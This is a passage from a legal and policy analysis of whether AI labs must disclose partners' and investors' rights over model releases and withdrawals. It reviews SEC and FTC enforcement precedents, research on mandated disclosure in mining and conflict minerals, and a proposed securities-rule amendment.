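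Revenue targets are harder to classify. Publishing Google's exact targets would reveal Anthropic's sales plans to competitors, but withholding them would prevent outsiders from judging how much pressure delaying a model would create. Anthropic could instead state whether a six-month delay to its next main model would probably cause it to miss a target, and how much funding depends on meeting that target. It would have to update that statement as its sales changed.

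Suppliers would have good reason to resist a broad clause excusing safety delays, since a lab that had ordered too many chips could invent a safety problem to avoid paying rent. A narrower clause could keep the rent due but extend the funding deadlines by the length of the delay, provided an outside evaluator confirmed the problem. In the hypothetical example, the lab would still lose $9 billion of revenue, but it could still receive the $10 billion.

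## Enforcement when control or safety facts were hidden

No known SEC case has concerned an investor's power over an AI lab's safety decisions. The nearest precedents involve a billionaire's loans, late ownership reports, a faulty airplane and a collapsed dam. They give a rough idea of what would happen to a lab that hid an investor's veto, or that promised to hold back dangerous models even though a partner could stop it from doing so.

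### Hidden loans and side deals

The activist investor Carl Icahn controls Icahn Enterprises, a listed holding company. From 2018 to 2022, he and his companies owned at least 85% of its units, which are similar to shares. He had pledged more than half of all the company's units as security for personal loans of about $5 billion. If the unit price fell far enough, his lenders could demand more security or early repayment (a margin call). Icahn therefore had a personal reason to avoid decisions that might lower the price, and other investors couldn't tell how strong that reason was.

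Item 403(b) of Regulation S-K requires a company to report any shares that its directors and top executives have pledged, because loans secured by those shares "have the potential to influence management's performance and decisions". In *In the Matter of Icahn Enterprises L.P.* (2024), the SEC found that the company had left such pledges out of its annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020, although the company and its advisers knew about them. The SEC only had to show that required information was missing, not that anyone meant to deceive investors.

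Icahn also had to keep his own Schedule 13D up to date. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Carl C. Icahn* (2024), he mentioned pledges in general terms in 1995, 2003 and 2005, then filed nothing about the loans until July 2023, despite dozens of new agreements and amendments. By then the short seller Hindenburg Research had publicly criticized the missing details. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million and Icahn $500,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

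A listed lab's founder who had borrowed against their shares could face the same pressure, since delaying a model might lower the share price and trigger a margin call. The lab would have to report the pledge if the founder were a director or top executive. No similar disclosure item covers a lender's veto over the lab's own borrowing, which could affect a delay just as much.

A month after the Icahn orders, the SEC settled with 23 investors and insiders over late reports of their holdings and trades, and with two public companies, partly for contributing to their insiders' late filings (Davis Polk's *SEC announces enforcement sweep targeting late beneficial ownership and insider transaction reports*). The penalties totaled just over $3.8 million. Alphabet, Google's parent, paid the most, $750,000 (InvestmentNews). Mondaq's *Continued SEC enforcement sweep* says the firm that paid this sum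 had filed 35 quarterly lists of its holdings late, along with several reports of insider trades. Another investor paid a penalty for filing a single Schedule 13D about six weeks late.

*SEC Enforcement Sweep Picks up Multiple Companies and Insiders with Late Filings* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) quotes an SEC official who said that shareholders rely on timely reports of "changes in potential controlling interests". The SEC found the late filers with data analytics, which works because a computer can compare a report's due date with its filing date. This method would not find a veto in a contract that nobody had filed.

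Shortly before the ride-hailing company Lyft went public in March 2019, one of its directors arranged for a large shareholder to sell its stake to a fund set up by an investment firm connected to him. The firm paid him millions of dollars for this work. Lyft approved the sale and negotiated some of its terms, but did not mention the director's interest in its annual report for 2019. The SEC treated this as a failure to disclose a related-party deal, and Lyft paid $10 million in September 2023. The disclosure rule applied because he was a director, and it probably would not have covered an investor with only nonvoting shares.

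### Misleading statements about safety and risk

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. A month later, Boeing assured the public in a press release that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC (2022), an internal review had already found that a flight control function called MCAS posed a continuing safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. Boeing omitted this from the press release and highlighted the parts of an Indonesian report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. About six weeks later, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told analysts and reporters that there had been no "surprise or gap" in the plane's certification, although he knew of information that cast doubt on this.

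The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, again without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC accused them of negligence, which is easier to prove than intent to deceive. The order describes a "failure to exercise reasonable care", as quoted by NYU SEED, a university database of SEC cases. An executive might be negligent in the same way if they announced that a lab was free to withdraw its models but hadn't asked the lawyers what the partners' contracts said.

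Vale, a Brazilian mining company, claimed to follow the "strictest international practices" and said that all its dams had certificates of stability. In January 2019 its Brumadinho dam collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC (2022) sued, alleging that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates. The SEC also alleged that Vale had known since at least 2003 that the dam was fragile and had removed auditors who threatened its certificates.

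Cooley PubCo's *Sustainability reports not liability free* (2023) emphasizes that many of the statements in the Vale case came from the company's sustainability reports. A lab's safety policy or website post could therefore support a fraud case even if the lab never repeated it in an SEC filing. But Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023, before any court had tested this theory at trial. The SEC also agreed not to oppose the dismissal of its allegations of intentional fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023).

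Boeing and Vale misled people about the condition of a plane and a dam, not about who could overrule their safety staff. An investor's veto would be a less direct cause of harm, so the SEC would have to explain why the veto mattered to shareholders before any accident had happened.

A company can also mislead investors by describing an existing problem as something that might happen. Facebook's filings warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, but the company had known since late 2015 that a researcher had passed such data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the SEC $100 million.

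In a more recent case, RTI Surgical, a medical technology company, shipped customers' orders early to reach its quarterly revenue targets. In August 2026 a federal court largely ruled for the SEC against its former chief executive, Brian Hutchison, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). The judge found that he knew the practice put future revenue at risk and that investors did not get adequate disclosure of it. A lab that rushed out a model to meet a funding target and presented the resulting sales as ordinary growth could face a similar accusation.

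### False claims about AI

The SEC has brought several cases over AI washing, in which companies make false or exaggerated claims about their AI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled charges that they had made false or misleading claims about their use of AI. They paid $400,000 between them, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders required human help. The SEC imposed no penalty, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

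The newest cases are cruder. In the autumn of 2026, the SEC sued two shell entities over a fake AI trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people (Romero, 2026, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*). The people behind it impersonated real financial advisers in WhatsApp groups. The case has little bearing on a lab that sells real models but describes its board inaccurately.

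The SEC's head of enforcement, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. According to EconoTimes, his main concern was whether the companies got the important facts right. Reuters did not name any company or filing under review, so there is no public evidence that the SEC is looking at investors' control rights. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly and for people who use AI to trick social media users, but neither description covers a partner's veto.

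### How late and how large the penalties are

| Company | Starting point | SEC charges | Delay | Company's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icahn Enterprises | Annual report for 2018, filed in early 2019 | August 2024 | About 5½ years | $1.5 million |
| Lyft | Annual report for 2019, filed in early 2020 | September 2023 | About 3½ years | $10 million |
| Boeing | Press release, November 2018 | September 2022 | 3 years and 10 months | $200 million |
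| Vale | Dam collapse, January 2019 | April 2022 | 3 years and 3 months | $55.9 million |
| Facebook | Annual report for 2015, filed in early 2016 | July 2019 | About 3½ years | $100 million |

In each of these cases, the company either left out something that a specific rule required it to disclose or made a misleading statement. Five cases chosen for their subject can't prove a general pattern, but the law gives reason to expect this one, because silence is unlawful only when there is a duty to disclose.

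The SEC acted against Boeing and Vale only after people had died, and against Facebook after a public scandal, but it acted against Icahn Enterprises and Lyft without a disaster. The late ownership reports were the easiest violations to find because they were visible in public filings. A false statement about a lab's control over its models is harder to find because the evidence is in a private contract. The SEC would probably need a whistleblower, a lawsuit between the lab and its partner, or an accident that led investigators to the contract.

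The SEC can also run out of time to seek a civil penalty. It generally has five years from the violation, even if nobody discovered the violation in that time. Microsoft's approval rights over OpenAI's major decisions were not public for about six and a half years. OpenAI was private and had no general duty to publish them, but a listed lab that hid a veto for that long might escape a penalty for its earliest misleading statements. Each new misleading statement would start a new five-year period.

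The payments were small for companies of this size. Icahn Enterprises paid less than 0.01% of its $20.9 billion in assets. Vale's settlement equaled about 29 hours of its net profit from the year before, which The Brazilian Report put at $16.7 billion. Natalie Unterstell, a Brazilian climate policy expert, told the publication that the sum was disproportionately low and would discourage openness by companies. For a lab that stood to lose $10 billion in funding by delaying a model, a penalty of this size several years later would be a minor cost.

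A company can lose more than the SEC's penalty. Boeing had also agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department in a related criminal case, according to Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022). Vale's market value fell by more than $4 billion after the collapse. Executives may care more about being personally named in a complaint, and two-thirds of the SEC's standalone cases in the year to September 2026 charged at least one individual. Nobody can count the companies that disclosed something awkward because they feared a similar case.

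Total enforcement has declined. The SEC (2026) filed 348 actions that year and obtained $343 million in civil penalties, so Boeing's $200 million penalty would have made up more than half of the total. The SEC's leaders reject these counts as a measure of success and regard the past year as a starting point, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency has emphasized fraud and the size of investors' losses, so an unused veto that has cost shareholders nothing would probably be a low priority.

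### Three statements by an imaginary lab

Suppose a listed lab's contract with a cloud partner requires the partner's consent before the lab releases a model, changes a release date or withdraws a model. The lab could mislead the public about this contract in several ways, which carry very different legal risks.

*The lab never mentions the veto.* This is the safest choice for the lab. After *Macquarie*, shareholders can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over silence alone. The SEC could still act if the lab had to file the contract, but the lab would argue that the contract was an ordinary supply agreement. If the SEC won, the Icahn orders suggest that a realistic penalty would be a few million dollars. If the lab left the veto out of a registration statement that should have included it, people who bought shares could also sue, possibly for much more than the penalty.

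*The lab states on its website that "our board alone decides on releases".* This is false, because the partner must agree. It gives the SEC its strongest case of the three, and the Vale complaint suggests that such a statement need not appear in an SEC filing. The SEC could charge negligence if the lab sold securities while making the claim. The lab might answer that its board decides and the partner only approves the decision afterward, but most readers would not understand "alone" that way.

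The lab would have a better defense on materiality, since it could argue that investors care about revenue and that the partner had never refused consent. The SEC could reply that the partner competes with the lab, or that the lab had told investors its safety record depended on the board's independence. Even so, the SEC would probably bring the case only after a dispute had exposed the contract, and by then the partner might already have blocked a withdrawal.

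*A lab warns in a risk factor that "partners may in future obtain rights that could affect our release decisions".* A partner already has such rights, so the warning is misleading, much as Facebook's was. It would be harder to challenge if the lab had written that "a partner's rights could affect our release decisions". That sentence would be accurate, though vague, as long as the partner had never used those rights. Once the partner had blocked a release, this wording could also be misleading.

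Private investors would be less certain of winning this third case than the SEC would be. American appeals courts disagree on when a company misleads readers by warning that something might happen when it already has. The Supreme Court took up this question in a case against Facebook, but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding the question.

### Private labs and the fraud rules

A private lab doesn't file annual reports, so the SEC can't charge it with omitting a veto from one under the rules it enforced against Icahn Enterprises and Lyft. But the fraud rules apply whenever a company sells shares, even if it sells them only to a few investors or its own staff. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a private shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed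 customers' purchases, when workers overseas were completing them by hand.

Investors in Nate allegedly did not know the truth, but a private lab's large investors usually read its main contracts before they buy. If they knew about the partner's veto, a false statement on the lab's website would not have deceived them, and the SEC would have trouble proving securities fraud. The people the statement did mislead, such as customers and safety researchers, bought no shares. Employees are a possible exception, because many receive stock without seeing the partner's contract.

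### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC can protect people who own no shares. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that is likely to affect their choices. The law covers both private and listed companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

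A lab's false claim to control its own releases could meet this test, but the FTC would have to connect the claim to customers' choices. A hospital might choose a lab's model because the lab promises to withdraw any version that gives dangerous advice. If the lab needed a cloud partner's permission to withdraw it, the promise would be misleading and the hospital would have good reason to care. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays might not care who can block a withdrawal, so the FTC would find it harder to show that the claim affected that person's choice.

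The FTC has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic since the summer of 2026. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported the investigation on September 30 and also named METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The investigation came amid scrutiny of security incidents that the labs had not previously disclosed, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). The FTC has since confirmed that it subpoenaed both labs about possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

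Most of what the public knows about the subpoenas comes from an unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC sent the subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, on October 14 to demand documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26, the day Anthropic published its registration statement, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but gave no details. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

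The FTC has not accused either lab of breaking the law, and no public account mentions investors' vetoes, licences or funding conditions. FTC staff know that such terms exist, because they read some of the labs' partnership contracts for the agency's 2025 report. The request for marketing materials could cover claims about who decides on releases, and documents about an incident could show that a partner had influenced the response, but these are guesses because outsiders have not seen the papers.

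The public may also learn nothing about control rights from the investigation. The FTC can close a case without announcing it, and it generally keeps the documents it collects confidential. If it finds deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first offense under Section 5, but it can obtain an order that forbids further deception and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019, after the FTC accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order on privacy, Facebook paid the agency $5 billion, 50 times what it paid the SEC for its misleading risk factor.

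## What happens when disclosure is made compulsory

No known study has tested what happens when an AI lab has to publish its investors' rights. The closest evidence comes from American rules on mine safety, minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and redacted contracts.

Publication could change a lab's conduct in four ways. Investors might pay less for shares in a lab whose contract lets a partner block a withdrawal. A regulator might read that term and intervene. Employees, customers or the public might press the lab to remove it. The lab and its partner might also write a different contract from the start because they know others will read it.

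### Mine safety records in financial reports

American mine operators must report safety information to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, which publishes it online. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the SEC to include the same injury and citation records in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a Form 8-K after receiving an imminent danger order, which marks a particularly serious breach. Because the records were already public, researchers could measure the effect of making them more prominent.

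Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to follow the disclosure rule with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the rule reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9%, apparently because of the safety improvements. Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the sample included 151 SEC-registered owners. The researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections can't explain the drop in citations.

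The study supports the idea that disclosure improved safety through its effect on investors. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order on Form 8-K, mutual funds' ownership of its shares fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. The median share price reaction to a citation was also 1.4 percentage points worse. The agency already had the records, so the improvement can't have come from regulators learning something new.

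The evidence on share prices is weaker than the evidence on safety. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that share prices fell by an average of only 0.39% after an imminent danger order. *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, a case study, compared one mining company's returns with a competitor's and found no significant reaction to the first company's regular safety disclosures. However, a comparison of two companies could easily miss an effect as small as 0.39%. Mine owners registered with the SEC may also differ from other owners in ways that affect safety.

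Christensen later warned in *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that companies covered by the rule would probably become less willing to run the most dangerous mines. Private or foreign companies could take over these mines, and there is little evidence that those companies treat miners better.

The mining results suggest that a single table collecting the facts about Amazon and Google now scattered through Anthropic's prospectus could have an effect, even if it contained nothing new.

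### Conflict minerals

Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act was meant to cut off money for armed groups in the eastern Congo. Companies that need tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold for their products must ask whether these minerals came from the Congo or one of nine neighboring countries, and in some cases trace the supply and file a report. The first filings were due in 2014. A court struck down one required statement on free-speech grounds but left the duty to file.

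Nobody can tell where ore came from once a smelter has refined it, so auditors certify smelters. *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) found that certified smelters made up 44.6% of the average company's list of smelters in 2014 and 81.9% in 2018. After a smelter gained certification, about 23 more companies named it as a supplier. Part of the rise in the certified share may reflect which companies chose to provide a list, since only 224 of 1,328 did so in 2014, compared with 512 of 1,119 in 2018.

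The researchers also measured public attention by counting how often people downloaded each company's report from the SEC. A hundred more downloads a year was associated with a certified share 1.2 percentage points higher two years later. Companies whose reports were downloaded more were also more likely to have dropped suppliers that failed to reduce their risks. This is the best evidence that disclosure works through public pressure, but the effect is small compared with the 37-point rise, and the average report had only 84 downloads a year. A famous brand might also explain both why people read a company's report and why the company chooses careful suppliers.

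Researchers disagree about whether the rule reduced violence. Baik and colleagues divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometers wide and compared mining areas with other areas, inside and outside the ten countries, before and after 2014. The chance of at least one conflict in a year fell by 3.3 percentage points in the ten countries' mining areas, relative to the rest. This is a large effect, since about 16% of all squares had a conflict in an average year.

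Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, tracked violence in the eastern Congo through 2022 and found no overall reduction. In affected areas with an average number of gold mines, violent events became 69% more likely. They found no clear effect around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines.

The two teams mainly disagree about when the law began to matter. Rockmore and colleagues start in July 2010, when it passed, because the Congolese government banned small-scale mining in the region that September and large electronics companies stopped buying from unverified smelters in 2011. Baik and colleagues' data begin in 2010, so on this view they lack a true baseline from before the law mattered. Baik and colleagues chose 2014 to measure what the filings themselves added, which is closer to the question of what disclosure does. But Rockmore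 and colleagues saw no visible change in violence in 2014, and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, concluded that peace and security had not improved with the rule. The evidence that the filings changed companies' purchases is much stronger than the evidence that they made people in the Congo safer.

Both teams found signs of more violence near gold mines, although Baik and colleagues call their own evidence weak. They cite an explanation from Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt's *More legislation, more violence?* (2018), that armed groups may have moved to gold from the other minerals because it is easier to smuggle and harder to trace. Investors could make a similar switch if labs had to publish vetoes but not funding conditions. An investor could give up a veto over withdrawing a model and instead ask for a revenue target that made withdrawal just as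 hard.

### Redactions after 2019

Since April 2019, companies have been able to black out parts of a filed contract without first asking the SEC. In *Silent Treatment*, Wilhelm and Byrne (2023) searched a database of filings for the phrases companies use to mark redactions.

| Year | Redacted exhibits | As a share of filed contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018 | 2,635 a year on average | 10% to 14% |
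| 2019 | 2,704 | 14% |
| 2020 | 3,944 | 18% |
| 2021 | 4,968 | 19% |
| 2022 | 4,247 | 19% |

The number in 2022 was 61% above the earlier average. The two lawyers had to change their search terms when the rule changed the standard wording, so some of the increase may come from the new terms. SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023) reports a smaller rise of 23% from a separate study by three accounting researchers. Both studies compare the years before and after a change that affected every company at once, so other events, including the pandemic, may have contributed to the increases.

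SEC staff rarely refused a request under the old system. From 2014 to 2018 they formally denied one, and companies withdrew about 1% after the staff objected. But the staff approved another 11% only after the company reduced or changed its redactions. If companies also redacted too much in 11% of the exhibits in 2022, about 470 exhibits contained redactions that the staff would once have questioned. This is a rough guess, because one request could cover several exhibits and companies may redact more freely when nobody checks first.

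Outsiders can't read the redacted passages, but they know what kinds of terms companies withhold. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) lists prices, specifications, deadlines and milestone payments. In a contract for aloe vera gel that the accounting researchers examined, the sensitive terms were prices, quantities and ingredients. At an AI lab, deadlines and milestone payments would matter most for safety.

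A company may redact only what is immaterial, so its executives should have no special reason to trade after filing a redacted contract. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) found that insiders traded more after such filings and that share prices took longer to absorb new information. This increase in trading was more pronounced after 2019, though prices did not adjust any more slowly than before. Bao, Gong and Su found that insiders' sales after redacted filings were especially profitable when the contract concerned research, licences or royalties. A licence to a lab's models would belong to that group.

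Companies redact contracts sometimes to hide bad news and sometimes to protect real secrets. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Nancy Su, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) used investors' bets against a company as a sign that its managers knew of trouble. When those bets were unusually high, the company tended to request more redactions in the next quarter. Companies that did so performed worse afterward, while those that requested redactions when the bets were low performed better. This indirectly supports the idea that disclosure affects companies through their investors, because managers would not hide these terms if they expected them to have no effect on the share price.

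Companies also redact with other readers in mind. In *Do Firms Leave Workers in the Dark Before Wage Negotiations?*, Yoo found that unionized companies redact more when wage negotiations are close. In *Tax-Related Disclosure Costs*, Su found more redactions at companies that face tougher scrutiny from the tax authority. Employees and regulators can evidently use contract terms, since companies would otherwise have little reason to hide the terms from them. Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu found that SEC staff sent more comment letters to companies that redacted, which supports the idea that disclosure can work through regulators, at least as far as asking questions.

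These studies are also the closest evidence on whether parties write different contracts because others will read them, and they are discouraging. The companies changed what outsiders could see, but none of the studies tested whether the companies changed the terms of their contracts.

### Filings that reveal little

A company can satisfy a disclosure rule with a statement that gives readers almost no information. GAO estimated that 62% of the companies that investigated their minerals' origins under the conflict minerals rule in 2023 reported that they could not determine the source, nine years after the first filings. Many may not know, because the ore passes through a long chain of suppliers. A lab would have less of an excuse, since it signed the contracts itself. But unless the rule required it to disclose the clauses themselves, it could still write that partners "may have certain rights"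 over its models.

More disclosure can also make the important terms harder to notice. *The Material Contracts Corpus* (2025) contains more than a million contracts that companies filed with the SEC between 2000 and early 2023, or about 45,000 a year. AI can search them, but *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) tested AI systems on complete annual reports and found a gap between retrieving a disclosure and using it in a judgment. An AI system might quote the veto in a lab's loan agreement when someone asks about vetoes, yet overlook it when someone asks whether the lab can afford a six-month delay.

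Investors might respond to a disclosure rule by replacing written rights with informal influence. None of these studies measured that, and it would be hard to measure because a phone call produces no filing. Microsoft's move from an observer seat at OpenAI to "regular stakeholder meetings" shows how easily it could happen. But informal influence is weaker than a written right, because investors can't ask a court to enforce it and a lab with plenty of cash can ignore it. A rule that led investors to replace vetoes with informal influence could therefore make labs less transparent but freer to delay a model.

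Companies can also avoid the rules for listed companies by staying private. Brannon and Jennings (2020) argue, but do not measure, that Uber spent ten years as a highly valued private company partly to avoid the costs of quarterly reporting. Wilhelm and Byrne count about 8% fewer public companies in 2022 than in 2012, excluding shell companies created for mergers, but they mention the growth of private investment as another cause. For a lab that can raise tens of billions of dollars privately, the cost of writing reports is trivial. Having to reveal a partner's veto might be a more serious reason to postpone a listing, unless private labs had to reveal such vetoes too.

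### From mines and minerals to AI labs

Christensen and his co-authors could detect an 11% change because there were many mines and citations were easy to count. But there are only a handful of frontier labs, each with custom contracts, and nobody publishes a count of delayed or overruled safety decisions. Even if a disclosure rule worked as well for labs as it did for mines, researchers probably couldn't prove it.

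Of the ways disclosure can change companies' behaviour, pressure from investors has the best evidence in mining, but it may be unreliable for labs. Shareholders dislike a danger order because it can close part of a mine. Some shareholders would welcome a partner's power to force an early release, however, because it could raise the lab's revenue.

Public pressure may work better on labs than on manufacturers. Few people read the average conflict-minerals report, whereas journalists and researchers were examining Anthropic's exhibits soon after the company filed them. Employees also put pressure on a lab, because it depends on a small number of researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire. However, only a few companies can supply computing on the scale a frontier lab needs, so a lab might be embarrassed by a term in its contract with Google and still have to accept it. A manufacturer under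 pressure can usually find another smelter, and the average company in Baik and colleagues' data listed 170.

Regulators would need the knowledge and the power to act on what they read. When the SEC asked for comments on the conflict-minerals rule in 2017, about 80% of the letters came from individuals, charities, religious groups and others who don't usually write to it. Christensen notes that many argued against the conflict itself rather than discussing whether the rule worked, and he thinks the SEC is poorly equipped for such questions. He would have preferred customs officers to enforce a duty to check where minerals came from. SEC staff could notice that a lab had left a licence out of its disclosure, but they have no particular expertise in judging whether the licence makes a model harder to withdraw.

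Anthropic's listing gives researchers a first chance to study labs directly. The exhibits from October 2026 record terms that Anthropic and its partners agreed to, mostly while it was private. Researchers could compare these with the contracts it files over the next few years to see whether vetoes disappear, revenue targets become more common or more text is blacked out. OpenAI would be a useful comparison while it stays private, but its contracts are mostly secret.

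## Changing the securities rules

The SEC could close many of the gaps in Anthropic's filing by amending Regulation S-K. The amendment would add an item on outsiders' rights over AI models, extend two existing items to large investors without votes, and limit what companies can black out. The SEC has not proposed such an amendment.

### A new item on outsiders' rights

The new item could read:

> Describe in plain English every right that lets anyone outside the registrant make, block, delay, penalize or disregard a decision to train, release, restrict, delay or withdraw an AI model, or to change its safeguards. Include any financing or supply term that could determine whether the registrant can afford such a decision. For each right, state who holds it, what triggers it, what it does, whether a safety delay suspends it, and when it ends.

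A separate definition would limit the item to companies that develop frontier models, so a retailer that builds its own product recommendation system would be exempt. Labs would include the description in registration statements and annual reports and update it quarterly.

The item applies even if the lab doesn't have to file the contract itself. This matters most for cloud and sales contracts, which labs can usually keep private as ordinary business. The word "disregard" covers licences that let a partner keep selling a model after the lab withdraws it, since the partner doesn't block the lab's decision but doesn't have to follow it either. The item does not cover rights to elect directors or overrule a trust, which the SEC could address by requiring labs to file agreements like Anthropic's trust agreement as exhibits.

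"Every right" is too broad. A lab may have thousands of business customers whose contracts promise 90 days' notice before it retires a model, and each promise could delay a withdrawal. The SEC should let labs describe their standard customer contracts in one sentence and omit any right that fails the public-safety test.

### Large investors and redactions

The second part would expand Item 403's table to include anyone who owns more than 5% of a company's total stock, voting or nonvoting, and also supplies the company or sells its products. These holders would then count as related persons under Item 404, and its exemption for loans would no longer cover them. Anthropic would have to list its dealings with Amazon and Google in one place and explain who approves them.

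Broadcom would still fall below the threshold. If it converted all $42 billion of its possible notes into shares at Anthropic's offer price, it would own just under 4% of the company. Its power over Anthropic comes from the lease and the notes, so only the new item would reveal that power.

Under the third part, a company could not black out the fact that a right covered by the new item exists, who holds it, what triggers it or what it does. Prices and technical specifications could stay confidential. A lab could also withhold an exact revenue target, such as Google's for Anthropic, if it disclosed how a six-month delay would probably affect the funding.

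The limit on redactions should also apply to a lab's publicly traded partners. If the "Specified Event" clause in Amazon's funding agreement with OpenAI gives Amazon a right over OpenAI's releases, Amazon would have to publish the definition it redacted, even while OpenAI is private.

### The item applied to an invented contract

Suppose a listed lab has a contract with Tarn Cloud, an invented company that owns 9% of the lab in nonvoting stock. The contract includes these terms:

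- Until 2031, Tarn may sell every model the lab releases. If the lab withdraws a model, Tarn may keep selling it for 120 days unless a government orders it to stop.
- Tarn will lend the lab $6 billion in March 2028, but only if the lab has released a successor to its main model by the end of 2027.
- The lab will pay Tarn $2.10 an hour for each processor.

The lab's disclosure might read:

> Tarn Cloud owns 9% of our stock and rents us computing capacity. If we withdraw a model, Tarn may continue to sell it for 120 days. A government order would end that period early, but a decision by our own safety staff would not. This right ends in 2031. Tarn has also promised to lend us $6 billion in March 2028. We will lose that loan if we do not release a successor to our main model by December 31, 2027, even if we delay it for safety reasons.

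| Contract term | Under current rules | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Sales for 120 days after a withdrawal | Probably private, in an ordinary sales contract | Public |
| Release deadline for the loan | Public only if the lab files the contract and leaves the date visible | Public |
| Tarn's dealings with the lab | Outside the related-party rules, because Tarn has no votes | Listed with the amounts |
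| Price per processor | Confidential | Confidential |

The disclosure is about 90 words long. A reader who had seen the lab's promise to withdraw any dangerous model at once would learn that Tarn could keep selling such a model for four months. To judge the loan deadline, the reader would also need the lab's accounts, which show how badly the lab needs $6 billion.

The amendment would also make it legally riskier for the lab to leave Tarn's rights out of a registration statement. Because a rule would require the information, people who bought the shares could sue under Section 11 if the omission was material.

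### The climate rule and the SEC's authority

The Securities Act lets the SEC require registration statements to include any information "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The SEC now reads those words narrowly because of a dispute over climate change, although they seem to allow almost anything.

In March 2024 the SEC voted 3 to 2 to make almost every listed company report on its climate risks. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month. It stopped defending the rule in March 2025, and that September an appeals court paused the case until the agency reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. The SEC proposed to rescind it on May 29, 2026. According to Debevoise's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026), the public could comment until August 3. The SEC does not appear to have made a final decision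 by early December. No court has ruled on whether the rule was lawful, and companies have never had to follow it.

Public pension managers asked the SEC to keep its climate disclosure rule, arguing that it requires companies to disclose valuable information the managers can't always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The withdrawal may also be challenged in court, since investor advocates question whether it is legal, according to Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*.

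The SEC's *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that "public interest" takes its meaning from the purposes of the securities laws, so new disclosures must resemble those that Congress listed, which concern a company's business and finances. It says they must also cover something that existing rules miss. The SEC adds that the climate rule pushed companies to manage climate risk in a particular way, and that how companies manage risk is a matter for state corporate law.

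The model item would do better than the climate rule on most of these points. Congress's list for registration statements includes material contracts, and the SEC's summary of what Congress wanted disclosed includes "management and control". The agency also cites Item 404 as a proper use of its power, because Congress was concerned about insiders' dealings with their own companies. Extending that item to a supplier that owns 14% of a lab is a fairly small step. And the model item covers only existing rights, so a lab would not have to set up a safety committee or explain why it lacks one.

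Requiring labs to disclose investors' control over safety decisions would also cost much less than the climate rule. The SEC expects to save companies about $4.9 billion a year by rescinding that rule, which would have made many of them measure emissions they did not track. A lab's lawyers already know what its contracts contain because they negotiated them.

The SEC's authority is less certain for annual reports than for registration statements. Annual reports come under a different law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The SEC reads that law as letting it add detail to the topics Congress listed or substitute comparable ones, but not add new topics. It would therefore have to present the item as more detail about material contracts or control.

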